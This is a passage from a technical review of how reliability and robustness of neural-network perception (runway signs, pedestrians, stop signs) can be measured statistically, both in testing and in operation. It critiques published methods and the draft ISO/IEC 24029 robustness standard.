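The published confidence limits also look too tight. For the Siemens points, the estimate is 0.004891 and the variance is 0.000004, so the formula gives a limit of about 0.0088. The paper's table lists 0.004899, which is the result of leaving out the square root. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the limits are wrong.

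Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that training data often do not follow the profile, because developers collect similar numbers of examples of every class. They assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the network beats random guessing in every cell, and admit that the second assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions. They also treat all the estimates as independent, which they say is hard to justify and mainly keeps the mathematics manageable. In the method's defence, they say they doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

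### From points to camera images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Dividing each dimension into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells in two dimensions and about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ in eight. Even a small MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (8 for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and rebuilds an approximate image from them. They estimated the profile in the compressed space and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported times per cell, this took about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10.

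They suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99 per cent of the profile and counting every input in the remaining cells as an error. This gives a sound limit but adds 0.01 to λ, 50 times the 2 × 10⁻⁴ that Pai allowed for losing a runway sign. Even with 99.99 per cent coverage, the untested cells would use up half of that allowance. They also mention giving untested cells the average error of the tested ones, which avoids this increase but guarantees nothing about rare conditions.

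In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the method by testing randomly selected regions instead of the most probable ones. Each region consists of one recorded image and noisy versions of it. The researchers average the regions' errors, weighting each by the region's estimated probability, and assume that the random selection is the main source of uncertainty.

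This scheme seems to count the profile twice. Dong and colleagues assume that the recorded images already follow the profile, so common conditions supply most of the regions before any weighting. Suppose 10 per cent of images are foggy, and clear and foggy images take up equally large parts of the compressed space. Fog and clear weather then have total weights in the ratio 0.1² to 0.9², so fog counts for only 1.2 per cent. Network A's error would be estimated at 0.0015 and B's at 0.0041, although the true values are 0.0049 and 0.0046, so A would wrongly appear better. An unweighted average over the same regions would be correct.

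Dong and colleagues tested their method on a simulated underwater vehicle, which had to detect six objects such as a pipe and a docking cage, and on a real wheeled robot, which had to detect five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the estimated error probability for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater vehicle. On the wheeled robot, it reduced mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable even as it becomes more robust.

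They also explain how to derive a target for the network from an analysis of the vehicle's hazards. But they had no numerical safety target for the underwater vehicle, so their estimates could not show whether it was safe enough. They suggest basing a target on the record of human divers and remote operators, for which data are scarce.

Errors within a region can also be too rare for plain random sampling to find efficiently. If one perturbation in a million causes an error, finding a few errors takes millions of runs. Both groups therefore use adaptive multilevel splitting on images. This method keeps the tenth of random perturbations that come closest to causing an error, samples new perturbations around them, keeps the closest tenth of those, and repeats. Six stages reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 samples per stage, this takes about 6,000 runs.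 The method works because a computer can run the network quickly and the correct answer for each noisy copy comes from the original image. It cannot speed up the search for road scenes that nobody has recorded.

### How many tests are enough

A team can avoid cells altogether by testing the network on real demands that occur as often as they will in use. If the failure probability is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about

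3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. After n tests without a failure, the team can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is no higher than 3 / n. A target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ needs about 15,000 such tests. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 24,000.

A system has to be much better than its target to pass reliably. One with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁴, half the limit, would complete 15,000 tests without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. If the maker does not know the profile and has to prove the target separately in ten weather conditions, the total rises to about 150,000 tests. By the same reasoning, a maker with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would need 3 billion hours without a failure. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take about eight years to reach that total, and the maker could not change the software in the meantime.

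The calculation depends on conditions set out in Zhao's 2026 paper. Each test must be an independent draw from the same profile, the system must keep a fixed configuration and start each test from the same state, and whoever judges the result must recognise every failure.

Tests provide less information when their results depend on each other. If the 12 images from an approach to a sign always succeed or fail together, 15,000 images provide only as much information as 1,250 independent tests, and the limit rises to 0.0024, twelve times the target. Results from different approaches can also depend on each other. Suppose 15,000 approaches take place on 20 days, and each day's weather alone decides whether the system works. The team then has only 20 independent observations, and can rule out only failure probabilities above 14 per cent.

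An error in the profile can be just as damaging. If some condition is r times as common in use as in the tests, and no other condition is more under-represented, the failure probability in use can be up to r times that in the tests. If fog makes up 5 per cent of the tests but 30 per cent of use, r = 6, and 15,000 tests without failure support a limit of only 1.2 × 10⁻³. A condition missing from the tests can add as much as its frequency in use to the failure probability. If snow occurs on one approach in 1,000 and was never tested, it could add 0.001, which is five times the target.

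Mistakes in judging the results matter too. If an inspector overlooks half of all failures, the team needs twice as many tests. If an automatic checker wrongly reports a failure for one in every 1,000 correct results, it will raise about 15 false alarms in 15,000 tests, and a good system will appear to fail.

Noisy copies of stored images cannot replace independent tests. A million variations on 100 street scenes may show precisely how the network handles those scenes, but they give little more information about the next scene than the original 100 images do. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as enlarging the test set with cases around each original image. This helps much more with failures caused by noise than with those caused by an unfamiliar object or background.

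### Tower robustness

In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) propose a single probability to replace several competing robustness scores. They object to an earlier version of probabilistic robustness that counts an image as robust if the share of perturbations causing errors is at most κ. If 8 per cent of perturbations cause errors, the image passes with κ = 10 per cent but fails with κ = 5 per cent, so a developer can raise the score by choosing a larger κ.

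Their *tower robustness* is the probability that the network is correct when both the image and the perturbation are random:

TR = Pr(F(x + δ) = y), for random x and random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The name "tower robustness" comes from the tower law, under which an overall average equals the average of the averages within groups. The 76 per cent calculated for the headlight network is an estimate of tower robustness. Zhao's guide credits a 2021 paper by Wang, Webb and Rainforth with an earlier, nearly identical quantity called total statistical robustness.

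Mu and Lim show that certified accuracy never exceeds tower robustness, because an image with a certificate stays correct under every permitted change. To obtain a guarantee on tower robustness, they test each image with random perturbations and find the share P of images for which a statistical test, at significance level α, concludes that errors do not exceed κ. Their lower limit is

(1 − κ)(P − α) / (1 + α).

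The limit is valid but looser than necessary. The derivation has a plus sign where the algebra gives a minus, and the denominator should be 1 − α. With the default value of 0.1 for both κ and α, a flawless network could reach only 74 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under the corrected formula. Smaller values of κ and α raise the limit, so developers have a reason to choose strict settings.

They also prefer an exact binomial test to a common approximation, the Agresti–Coull interval, which can mislead when samples are small or errors rare. The concern is reasonable, but their example does not support it. In the example, 2 of 30 perturbations cause errors, and they test whether the true share is above 1 per cent. They claim that the two methods disagree, but both suggest that it is. The approximation puts the share above 1.5 per cent, and in the exact test, a true share of 1 per cent would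 produce two or more errors in 30 only 3.6 per cent of the time.

Mu and Lim compared six training methods on the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a method that trains on the most harmful part of a random set of perturbations had the highest guarantee, at over 90.6 per cent. Standard adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80 per cent. On MNIST, all the methods did well except ordinary training and a method designed for certification.

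The CIFAR-10 ranking differs from the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which adversarial training mostly came out ahead. This may be partly because tower robustness includes errors that the network makes without noise, which adversarial training tends to increase. Mu and Lim also tested only one network per method on each data set, so their ranking is weaker evidence than a comparison of 229 networks.

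Tower robustness is the right kind of probability, but for a strict target it has the same sample-size limit. To guarantee 99.98 per cent, κ must be no larger than 2 × 10⁻⁴, which takes about 15,000 error-free perturbations per image at 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 images that means 150 million runs, which is feasible on a computer. But even if 10,000 independent images all passed, they would show only that at most 3 in 10,000 images are bad, and the target allows 2. The perturbations were also small, uniformly distributed pixel changes around test images, so the result applies in operation only if a camera receives similar images with similar noise.

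### When nobody knows the profile

The remaining objection is that developers seldom know how often each condition will occur. Zhao and colleagues reply that estimating a profile requires no labels, so a team can use recordings from earlier products, simulations and expert judgement, and update the estimate once the system is in service. This makes the task easier, but recordings seldom contain rare conditions, which may cause most of the failures.

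*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the approach to groups of language-model agents, instead calculates with a range of profiles. Its method divides demands into groups of similar difficulty and estimates the failure probability in each. For the profile it uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, which avoids committing to one prior belief about usage. If m of M recorded demands belong to a group, the expected share of that group lies between

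m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s is the weight given to prior belief, usually 1 or 2.

Suppose the car maker has a log of 20 journeys, one of them foggy, and sets s = 2. The expected share of fog then lies between 4.5 and 13.6 per cent, so the maker cannot tell from the log which network makes fewer errors. Network A's error lies between 0.0028 and 0.0063, and network B's between 0.0043 and 0.0048. A maker who can tolerate 0.005 could therefore accept B but not A. These ranges account only for uncertainty in the expected share of fog, and the actual share may well fall outside 4.5 to 13.6 per cent because the log is so short. The formula also has no term for a condition that nobody listed, such as smoke from a roadside fire.

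## Measuring robustness during operation without labels

The fourth step of the argument for a gap is that the labels, and usually the operational profile, are missing once a system is in use. A team needs both to calculate a failure rate and keep it up to date. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a system's surroundings change over its lifetime, so its safety case must include evidence that it will continue to operate safely after release.

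### Why the labels are missing

Labeling takes a lot of work. In a dissertation on image classifiers, Guerriero points out that monitoring can produce a huge amount of data, and that people have to determine the correct answers by hand. At ten seconds per image, a person would need 100 hours to label one hour's output from a camera that takes ten images a second.

Labels can also come too late. Robots and vehicles process images too fast for human oversight, according to *Automatic Open World Reliability Assessment* (2021). *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) adds that technical and social constraints may prevent a maker from collecting the images at all.

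Some failures are never recorded. If a network misses a "No Entry" sign but the pilot sees it, nobody may ever learn that the network was wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) cites car companies' disengagement reports as evidence that weather and light affect perception. These reports list occasions on real roads when automated driving stopped and a person took over, so they would not include a car that drove past an undetected pedestrian who stayed on the pavement.

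A system can still record its inputs, its answers and the values of its neurons. Engineers can run a second network on the same images and note where the two disagree. Most classifiers also give a confidence for each answer. The usual formula, called softmax, converts the network's scores v into numbers that add up to 1:

P(j) = e^(vⱼ) / Σ e^(vᵢ), summed over all possible answers i

Scores of 3 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian" give a confidence of 0.88 in "pedestrian", but this is not the probability that the answer is right. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can give wrong answers with high confidence.

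### Five distances between distributions

One way to use such records is to measure how far their distribution has shifted. *SafeML* describes a monitor that does this and reports tests on artificial sets of points and on simulated network traffic that included intrusions.

The 2023 doctoral thesis *Evaluating Artificial Neural Network Robustness for Safety-Critical Systems* lists measurement without labels among four obstacles to using neural networks in safety-critical systems. It includes the 2019 review by Zhang and Li and a later study they wrote with Yang, published in a journal in 2025. Zhang, Li and Yang compared five measures to find out whether distances between networks' outputs could identify the most robust of several networks.

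To see how the measures differ, suppose a network's confidence is always 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. These values occur in 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the test images (the shares pᵢ), and in 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the images encountered in operation (the shares qᵢ).

| Distance | How to calculate it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Largest gap between the two cumulative shares | 0.20 |
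| Wasserstein distance | Least average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other | 0.06 |
| Hellinger distance | √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)) | 0.15 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) | 0.085 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | √(Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − qⱼ) kᵢⱼ), over all pairs of values i and j | 0.21 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.20 because 30 per cent of the test images have a confidence of 0.7 or less, compared with 50 per cent of the images in use. In the last row, kᵢⱼ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical values and decreases as the distance d between them grows; the example uses e^(−d²/0.08).

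The Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence compare the shares value by value, regardless of how far apart the values are. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the values shift. If a fifth of the images fell from 0.9 to 0.7, it would be 0.04, and if they fell to 0.5, it would be 0.08. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be 0.20 in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also becomes infinite if a value occurs on the test set but never in operation.

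Zhang, Li and Yang took 20 networks from RobustBench, the leaderboard for defences against attack. Ten were for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and five for ImageNet. They corrupted the images in various ways and degrees to imitate shifts that might occur in operation. The Wasserstein distance gave the best ranking of the networks on both CIFAR collections, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gave the best ranking on ImageNet. Maximum mean discrepancy was a reliable second choice.

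A good ranking is useful to a system that can switch between networks, which is the intended application. It does not provide a failure rate, and the best of five networks may still fail far too often. The evidence for the ranking is thin on ImageNet, where five networks form only ten pairs. Because the best distance depended on the data, a team with a new kind of image would need labels to find out which distance works best.

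Artificial corruption also leaves out changes that are common in operation. Adding noise to a fixed test set doesn't change the mix of correct answers, but driving somewhere new can. Suppose a car moves from a suburb, where 5 per cent of images contain a pedestrian, to a city centre, where 30 per cent do. A perfect detector makes no errors in either place, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for its answers is 0.25 because it reports pedestrians in 30 per cent of images instead of 5. For the useless network from an earlier example, which always answers "no pedestrian", the statistic is zero, so ranking the two networks by how little their outputs changed would put the useless one first, even though its accuracy falls.

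### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

A more ambitious aim is to estimate accuracy itself. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 90 per cent of the images that contain one and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the others. Pedestrians appear in 5 per cent of the test images, so the detector reports a pedestrian in 6.4 per cent of them, and its accuracy is 97.6 per cent. In operation, it starts to report pedestrians in 28.4 per cent of images.

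A reported share of about 28.4 per cent is compatible with two situations in which the detector's accuracy is very different. The car may have moved to the city centre. If 30 per cent of images there contain a pedestrian and the detector works as well as before, it reports a pedestrian in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 28.4 per cent of images, and its accuracy is 95.6 per cent. Or the car may still be in the suburb, where new advertising columns set off false alarms in a quarter of the images without pedestrians. The detector then also reports a pedestrian in about 28.4 per cent of images, but its accuracy is 75.6 per cent.

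An engineer who looked at the images could tell a city centre from a suburb, but doing so amounts to labelling some of them. Accuracy in use is

A = Σ Pr(x) · Pr(y = F(x) | x), summed over all inputs x

where F(x) is the network's answer and y the correct one. Unlabelled data show how often each input occurs and what the network answers. They contain nothing about the second factor, which is the probability that this answer is correct. If a country changed the meaning of a road marking, the images and the network's answers would stay exactly the same, while right answers became wrong. No calculation that uses only the images and the answers could detect the difference. Estimating accuracy without labels is therefore impossible unless the team assumes something about how the data have shifted.

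The most common assumption is *covariate shift*, which Hodge and colleagues define as a change in how often inputs occur while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. A team can then take the label probabilities from its labelled test set and only has to update the input frequencies. The test images must still resemble those in use, because a camera hardly ever records the same image twice.

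Another assumption, usually called *label shift*, is that only the proportions of the correct answers have changed. The team can then calculate the share of images with pedestrians as (0.284 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 30 per cent and estimate accuracy at 95.6 per cent. If the advertising columns caused the change instead, this estimate is 20 percentage points too high.

A third method estimates accuracy from the network's confidence. If the network classifies 96 per cent of the test images correctly, the team finds the confidence threshold that 96 per cent of all the test images exceed, say 0.7. The team then uses the share of images above 0.7 in operation as its estimate of accuracy. The estimate falls when the network's confidence drops, which often happens in fog. But the method counts every answer above the threshold as correct, including a false alarm with a confidence of 0.95.

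All three methods can work well when their assumptions hold. For a safety case, though, the team would have to justify the chosen method's assumption for the conditions it knows least about, and it cannot do so from the unlabelled data alone.

### Reshaping the test set

Cheng and colleagues assume covariate shift and try to rebuild the test set so that it resembles the data in use. For each of several neurons, usually near the network's output, the device keeps a histogram of how often the neuron's value fell into each of a set of ranges, or bins. Nobody has to store the images, and privacy is less of a problem because histograms don't contain faces.

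The team makes the same histograms for its labelled test set. It counts the two sets of data as similar if

|share in use − share in the test set| ≤ ε, for every neuron and every bin

where ε is a small tolerance. If they are not similar, a program looks for the smallest number of test images whose removal would make them so. It represents each removable image by a variable that is 1 if the image goes and 0 if it stays, and minimises the sum of these variables. Finding the answer can be hard because removing an image that corrects one neuron's histogram may distort another's. The team finally recalculates its safety measure on the images that remain, using the labels it already has.

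Suppose a test set has 9,000 clear images and 1,000 foggy ones, and one neuron has a high value only in fog. In operation, its value is high in 30 per cent of images. Removing about 6,670 clear images from the test set leaves 2,330 clear and 1,000 foggy ones, which matches the proportion in operation. Network A from the previous section, which got 0.1 per cent of clear images and 4 per cent of foggy ones wrong, would then have an estimated error of about 1.3 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. The correction is valuable, but it removes two thirds of the test set. For a network that made no errors in the test, the 3 / n rule would therefore give an upper limit of 0.0009 instead of 0.0003.

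Cheng and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20 neurons and a tolerance of 0.01. Sevens, eights and nines were heavily overrepresented in their test set, each making up around 20 per cent of the images. A further 5,300 images, in which these digits were much rarer, served as simulated operational data. The program could remove between 7,000 and 20,000 images, depending on the experiment, and usually finished within 15 minutes on a laptop. In most of the experiments, removing images brought the mix of digits in the test set closer to that in the simulated operational data, although the program had used only the neurons' values.

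This result is encouraging, but Cheng and colleagues checked the mix of digits, not the safety measure. A reduced test set could contain the right number of sevens and still lack the badly written ones that the network gets wrong. Cheng and colleagues call the result preliminary and say the method needs trials in more complex, real situations.

The method has weaknesses that a larger trial would not remove. It treats each neuron's histogram separately, so it can miss new combinations of activations. Suppose one neuron responds to darkness and another to rain. Half the test images are dark and dry, and the other half are bright and wet. In use, half are dark and wet, and the rest are bright and dry. Each neuron is active in half the images in both cases, so the histograms match and the program removes nothing, even though half the images in use show dark, wet roads, on which nobody has tested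 the network.

It also depends on the monitored neurons responding to the change. Cheng and colleagues assume that these neurons adequately reflect the inputs. If a network misses pedestrians with large umbrellas because its neurons respond to them as they would to an empty road, the histograms will not show an increase in umbrellas when the weather changes.

Finally, the program can only remove images, so it cannot represent snow if the test set has none. If snow produces neuron values unlike any in the test set, the program will find no solution, which at least alerts the team. If snow produces neuron values like those for fog, the program will return an estimate for fog.

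### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Other methods assess each input as it arrives. Ferreira and colleagues define a *safety monitor* as a component that checks whether the system is violating a safety property and, if so, triggers a corrective action, such as braking or handing control to a person. It can examine the network's input, its internal values or its output. Many monitors for neural networks are out-of-distribution detectors, which give each input an anomaly score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

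"Out of distribution" can mean outside the data the network learned from or outside the operating domain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not have learned the sign because too few training images show it. The network may also fail to learn another sign because of how developers set up the training. Only the Chinese sign invalidates the safety case's assumptions about where the car drives, but the car may misread any of the three.

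Ferreira and colleagues stress that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some ordinary inputs are dangerous, so they want researchers to judge monitors by how well they detect wrong answers rather than unusual inputs. A network with no category for dogs will always misclassify a dog crossing the road, but a network trained on summer images may still recognise pedestrians in winter clothes.

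Suppose a network makes errors on 95 of 9,500 ordinary images (1 per cent) and 100 of 500 unusual ones (20 per cent). A perfect detector of unusual images would raise 500 alarms, but only 100 of them would be for errors. It would raise no alarm for the 95 errors on ordinary images, which are nearly half of the total. Counting alarms would therefore not give the number of errors or a limit on it.

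Researchers usually evaluate these detectors with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that would raise a false alarm on half the ordinary images, but a car has to use a single threshold and can tolerate only a few false alarms.

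*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading the average can be. The researchers trained two types of network on CIFAR-10, each in three ways, and used photographs from Tiny ImageNet as the unusual inputs. One detector used 1 minus the network's highest confidence as the anomaly score. The other, OpenMax, compared the network's output with the typical pattern for each class. For both types of network, AUROC was higher with the better-trained versions than with the plain one.

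| Network and training | Detector | AUROC | Unusual images detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, plain | OpenMax | 0.83 | 41% |
| DenseNet, altered images and variable learning rate | OpenMax | 0.86 | 0% |
| DenseNet, altered images and variable learning rate | Highest confidence | 0.87 | 42% |

OpenMax's AUROC was higher with the better-trained network, but at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the share of unusual images it detected fell from 41 per cent to zero. The detection rate was zero in three of the twelve combinations of network, training and detector.

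For example, if a detector scores 6 per cent of the ordinary images above all the unusual images and the rest below them, its AUROC is 0.94. But if it may flag only 5 per cent of the ordinary images, it detects no unusual images, because those 5 per cent all score higher.

The test was flawed, as Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge, because the two collections overlap and no detector could have separated them completely. Even so, the best combination missed 58 per cent of the unusual images at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which is already high. At ten images a second, that rate produces one false alarm every two seconds. If one image in 1,000 is unusual, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be genuine.

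Judging a batch of images together can reduce false alarms, because a shift in the average stands out more than a single odd score. A small share of unfamiliar images is still difficult to see. *Automatic Open World Reliability Assessment* plots the scores of three normal batches next to those of batches with 3, 5 and 20 per cent unfamiliar images, and they are hard to tell apart by eye. A network that got all the images in the 3 per cent wrong would fail 150 times as often as Pai's limit for losing a runway sign allows.

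A monitor can make a system safer without measuring how safe it is. If the network makes dangerous errors with probability p and the monitor catches a share d of them in time for a safe response, the remaining probability is

p(1 − d).

With p = 0.001, the monitor would have to catch 80 per cent of dangerous errors to reach 2 × 10⁻⁴. To find d, the team needs many examples of the network's real errors, and identifying them requires labelled data from conditions like those in operation.

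### Disagreement between perception models

A team can also run several networks on the same images. When two classifiers give different answers, at least one is wrong, so disagreement reveals errors without labels. If they disagree on 10 per cent of images, their error rates must add up to at least 10 per cent, so the worse one is wrong on at least 5 per cent. This lower limit on errors requires no assumption about the shift. But a safety case needs an upper limit, which disagreement cannot provide because two networks that always agree may both be wrong.

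*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement among five object detectors to study how they recognise a stop sign. The researchers, from the US standards institute NIST, chose two versions of the YOLO family of fast detectors and three detectors of a newer design called DETR. All five were trained on the same photographs, the MS COCO dataset. For each image, the researchers set any "stop sign" probability below 0.20 to zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five probabilities. They use the standard deviation as a rough substitute for the detectors' unknown uncertainty.

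They linked the mean to a driving task. A car travelling at s kilometres per hour, with a reaction time of r seconds on a road with friction f, needs

s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

metres to stop comfortably. At 48 kilometres per hour (30 miles per hour), with a reaction time of one second and friction of 0.75, this is nearly 26 metres. The mean probability had to reach 0.75 before the car came that close to the sign, and stay there. Vassilev and colleagues chose the threshold for this scenario and do not offer it as a general safety standard. If one detector misses the sign, the other four must average at least 0.94, and if two miss it, the mean cannot reach 0.75.

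The first set of tests covered 972 simulated scenes, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set used more extreme weather and additional obstructions, including graffiti, bushes and a patch designed to fool a network. The detectors passed in a large share of the scenes. Fog and a low sun degraded detection the most, obstructions delayed recognition, and both effects were greater at a distance. A limited number of test drives with a real vehicle, used as a qualitative check, also showed perception getting worse, in line with the simulations.

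Linking perception to stopping distance improves on a plain accuracy score because it shows whether the detectors recognise the sign in time. However, Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance for every scene, including those with heavy rain. By their formula, the car needs about 51 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25. A scene in which the mean reaches 0.75 at 30 metres therefore passes their test, even though the car could not stop comfortably in that distance on such a road.

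In the simulation, the researchers know that there is a stop sign ahead, so they can infer from a low mean that the detectors have failed. On a real road, this knowledge is missing, and a low mean usually indicates that there is no sign. The standard deviation helps only when the detectors disagree. If four detectors give 0.94 and one gives 0, the standard deviation is 0.38, which is a clear warning, but if all five give 0, it is 0, just as it is on an empty road. Dense fog could make every camera-based detector miss a sign at once, and detectors trained on the same photographs may well share other blind spots.

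Disagreement between detectors is still a useful trigger for caution, especially when fog makes some of them fail but not all. When every camera network misses a sign, a different kind of sensor or an accurate map could still indicate it.

### Labelling a sample from use

The team can draw a random sample of situations from real use and pay people to label only those afterwards. Because the sample is random, it follows the operational profile, so the team doesn't need to know the profile. For the runway signs, the previous section's rule requires about 15,000 approaches without a lost sign to support a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If a person needs a minute to check each approach, that is 250 hours of work, which an aircraft manufacturer could afford.

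In practice, the aircraft must use its position on the airport map to decide when to record an approach, because a sample based on the network's detections would exclude the signs it missed. The approaches must also be independent, and the result applies to the period in which the aircraft recorded them. For a moderate target like this one, the problem in the fourth step of the argument mainly adds work and doesn't prevent the measurement. But for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, labelling a sample is no more feasible than testing for 3 billion hours.

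Signals such as disagreement or anomaly scores can direct labelling to where errors are likely, but many unflagged inputs still need labels. Suppose a monitor flags 1 approach in 1,000. The team labels 200 flagged approaches and finds 10 lost signs, so flagged approaches contribute about 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of losing a sign. That leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit for unflagged approaches. To show that these stay within their share, the team has to label about 20,000 of them and find no lost signs.

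## Acceptance thresholds in AI standards and European law

An acceptance threshold is the value a measurement must meet to satisfy a requirement, such as the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on lost runway signs. Standards bodies and the European Union have written robustness rules specifically for AI, but so far these mostly require developers to choose a threshold and justify it. The rules could close the gap if they required developers to derive the threshold from a tolerable rate of harm and show that the network meets it in use.

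### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, gives an overview of statistical methods, which measure performance on sets of data, formal methods, which prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods, such as field trials and benchmarks. The European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), has the same text. The document only provides background on existing methods and contains no requirements. Tamponi and colleagues nevertheless call it a harmonised standard at one point, which would mean that following it helps a supplier show compliance with EU law.

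Part 2, published in August 2023, covers formal methods. A team writes the network as an exact mathematical function, states the requirement as a formula, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or no result. The requirement can include a threshold, such as a limit on how much the output varies, or leave it open, for example to find how large a range of inputs gives a stable output. The team also has to describe the domain through clearly defined attributes. In ISO/IEC's face-detector example, faces must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and typically be more than 70 per cent visible.

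Most proofs cover only small changes to one test image and guarantee nothing about other images. A global property instead holds for every possible input. ISO/IEC considers global properties practical where each input variable has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. A team could require, for example, that the network never advise a climb while another aircraft is close overhead, whatever the speeds and angles. A proof of this property would directly support a safety requirement without an operational profile, because an answer that never occurs has zero probability in any profile. But nobody can write a comparable condition for a camera image, because no range of pixel values defines a pedestrian.

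Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is the most relevant to failure rates, but it is still a draft. ISO/IEC closed its vote on the December 2025 text on 28 April 2026 and listed the document as under development in June.

### Duties over the life of a network

The draft attaches duties to the stages of a system's life, from first concept to retirement. The most important ones for a network with frozen weights are these:

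| Stage | What the draft asks for | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify the perturbations and the robustness measures, then set thresholds and justify them | The value of each threshold |
| Design and development | Describe the data, and set further thresholds if new risks appear | The level of detail |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its threshold, with perturbations both separate and combined | The number of tests and the choice of combinations |
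| Deployment | Check that a move to different hardware or software has not broken a threshold | The extent of the check |
| Operation | Regularly collect data representative of use, and apply the same thresholds | The interval, the proof that the data are representative, and the source of labels |

Setting the threshold before the test prevents a team from relaxing it after a poor result. However, ISO/IEC allows a team to skip the threshold at inception and set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". If the first version of a detector misses 12 per cent of pedestrians in fog, the team could set the threshold at 15 per cent and justify it by the baseline, without considering how many missed pedestrians would be tolerable. Pai instead started from the permitted failures per flight hour and calculated a limit for each image without knowing how well the network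 performed.

The draft requires tests on "meaningful combinations" of perturbations, such as rain at night, but has no rule for choosing them, and the choice also affects safety. Ten perturbations form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a team will leave most of them out.

Of the duties in the draft, testing in operation comes closest to what safety engineers need. The draft sets more frequent assessments for high-risk applications. But a car maker might collect images only from customers who agree to share them, and those customers might drive mostly in cities. The maker would have to document and justify this choice, but the draft includes no test of whether the images represent all driving.

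The draft also does not specify where the labels come from. It mentions annotation only as an extra step that some methods need. A team that measured accuracy during validation would have to label new images to apply the same threshold again, whereas a team that counted how often added noise changed the network's answer could repeat its test on unlabelled images. The second team could meet the duty with little extra work, but its test would count a stable wrong answer as a success.

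The draft also does not state what should happen when a network in service fails to meet its threshold. For automated vehicles, Nolte and colleagues argue that the maker must reassess the system and issue updates if evidence from the road shows that developers underestimated a risk. In severe cases, they argue, a good safety culture requires that the maker be able to ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem.

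### What counts as a pass

A threshold would not make sense for some of the methods in the draft. One of them estimates a lower bound on the smallest change that alters a network's answer. Suppose the score for "car" exceeds the score for "lorry" by 4, and each unit of change to the image can reduce that lead by at most 0.5. The answer then cannot change until the image has changed by 8 units. Nobody can check this rate for every possible image, so the method samples it at many points and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima. Another method measures the curvature of the surface formed by the network's outputs. ISO/IEC recommends using both methods only to compare networks, not to assess one network in absolute terms, which suggests that some robustness scores are suitable for choosing between networks but cannot show that any of them is good enough.

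Other methods give a pass or fail result. A team can run targeted tests, such as adding typing errors to sentences, and count the share of cases that fail. Under the draft, the system "shall be considered robust" if the measured failure rate is below the threshold. The clause sets no minimum number of tests and no confidence level, so a system can pass even if its true failure rate is above the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a system has no failures in 100 tests, its measured rate is zero and it passes. By the 3 / n rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which is 150 times the threshold.

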